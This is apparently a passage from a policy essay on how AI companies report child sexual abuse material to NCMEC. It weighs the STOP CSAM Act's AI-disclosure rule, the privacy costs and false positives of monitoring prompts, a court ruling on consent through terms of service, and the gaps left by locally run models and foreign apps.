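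The STOP CSAM Act would also require companies to say whether software or AI had created or altered a file, if that information was reasonably available. Companies that knowingly left it out could face penalties of $50,000 to $250,000. Techdirt objects that the wording is so broad it would cover a real abuse photograph that someone had merely brightened. Companies might then tick the box for almost anything, making it even less useful to police than it is now.

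Politicians have also found the present categories unclear. In June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a senator from Georgia, asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to give separate figures for chatbots, generated CSAM (including the output of nudification apps), and reports that police could act on. In April, OpenAI published policy proposals that included better reporting by companies, with advice from NCMEC and Thorn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). Asking for the information in a standard form would make Ossoff's questions much easier to answer.

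### The privacy cost of monitoring prompts

Unlike an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, an AI service has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the company can monitor everything its users write. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and past, and a survivor describing childhood abuse may use some of the same words as an offender.

As with scanning private messages, even a very low error rate would produce many mistakes. If a service received a billion prompts a day and its software wrongly flagged one in a million, it would flag about 181,000 innocent prompts in six months, more than all the reports OpenAI sent in the first half of 2026. Human reviewers can stop most of these from becoming reports, but this means strangers read the users' conversations.

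Company monitoring already brings far more incidents to the authorities' attention than police requests do. In the same six months, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC and received 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Many of the reports concern serious crimes, but they start with a company's software rather than a judge's decision that there is reason to search.

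American users may find it hard to challenge such reports in court. Adam Blocker argued that Dropbox had violated his Fourth Amendment rights by telling NCMEC about CSAM in his account. The Seventh Circuit held in 2026 that he had in effect consented by accepting Dropbox's terms of service, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). AI companies also require users to accept terms, so a court might apply the same reasoning to prompts.

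Companies could make reports less intrusive but still useful by having a person confirm every text-only report and by sending NCMEC the flagged exchange instead of the user's whole history. Police could still ask a judge for the rest. These shorter reports would occasionally omit something important, but they would keep private most of what a wrongly suspected user had written.

### When no company sees the prompt

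AI services cannot make these reports when someone runs a model on their own computer. Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote that people could already easily generate realistic explicit images on consumer hardware.

Some online services don't report. Foreign companies report voluntarily, and they make up 23% of the companies registered with the CyberTipline. A foreign company that runs a nudification app may receive every photograph and request and report none of them. Ossoff asked NCMEC which companies had not registered after it contacted them, and which of those had AI tools that appeared in other companies' reports.

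Stricter monitoring by OpenAI or xAI could lead some offenders to use other services or their own computers instead. The number of reports from the large companies might then fall even if people were making as much abuse material as before.

In Anderegg's case, Instagram made the first report after he allegedly sent images to a child. Meta learned from the messages which model he had used, but it could report him only because he had contacted someone on its platform. No company would have had anything to report if he had kept the images on his laptop.
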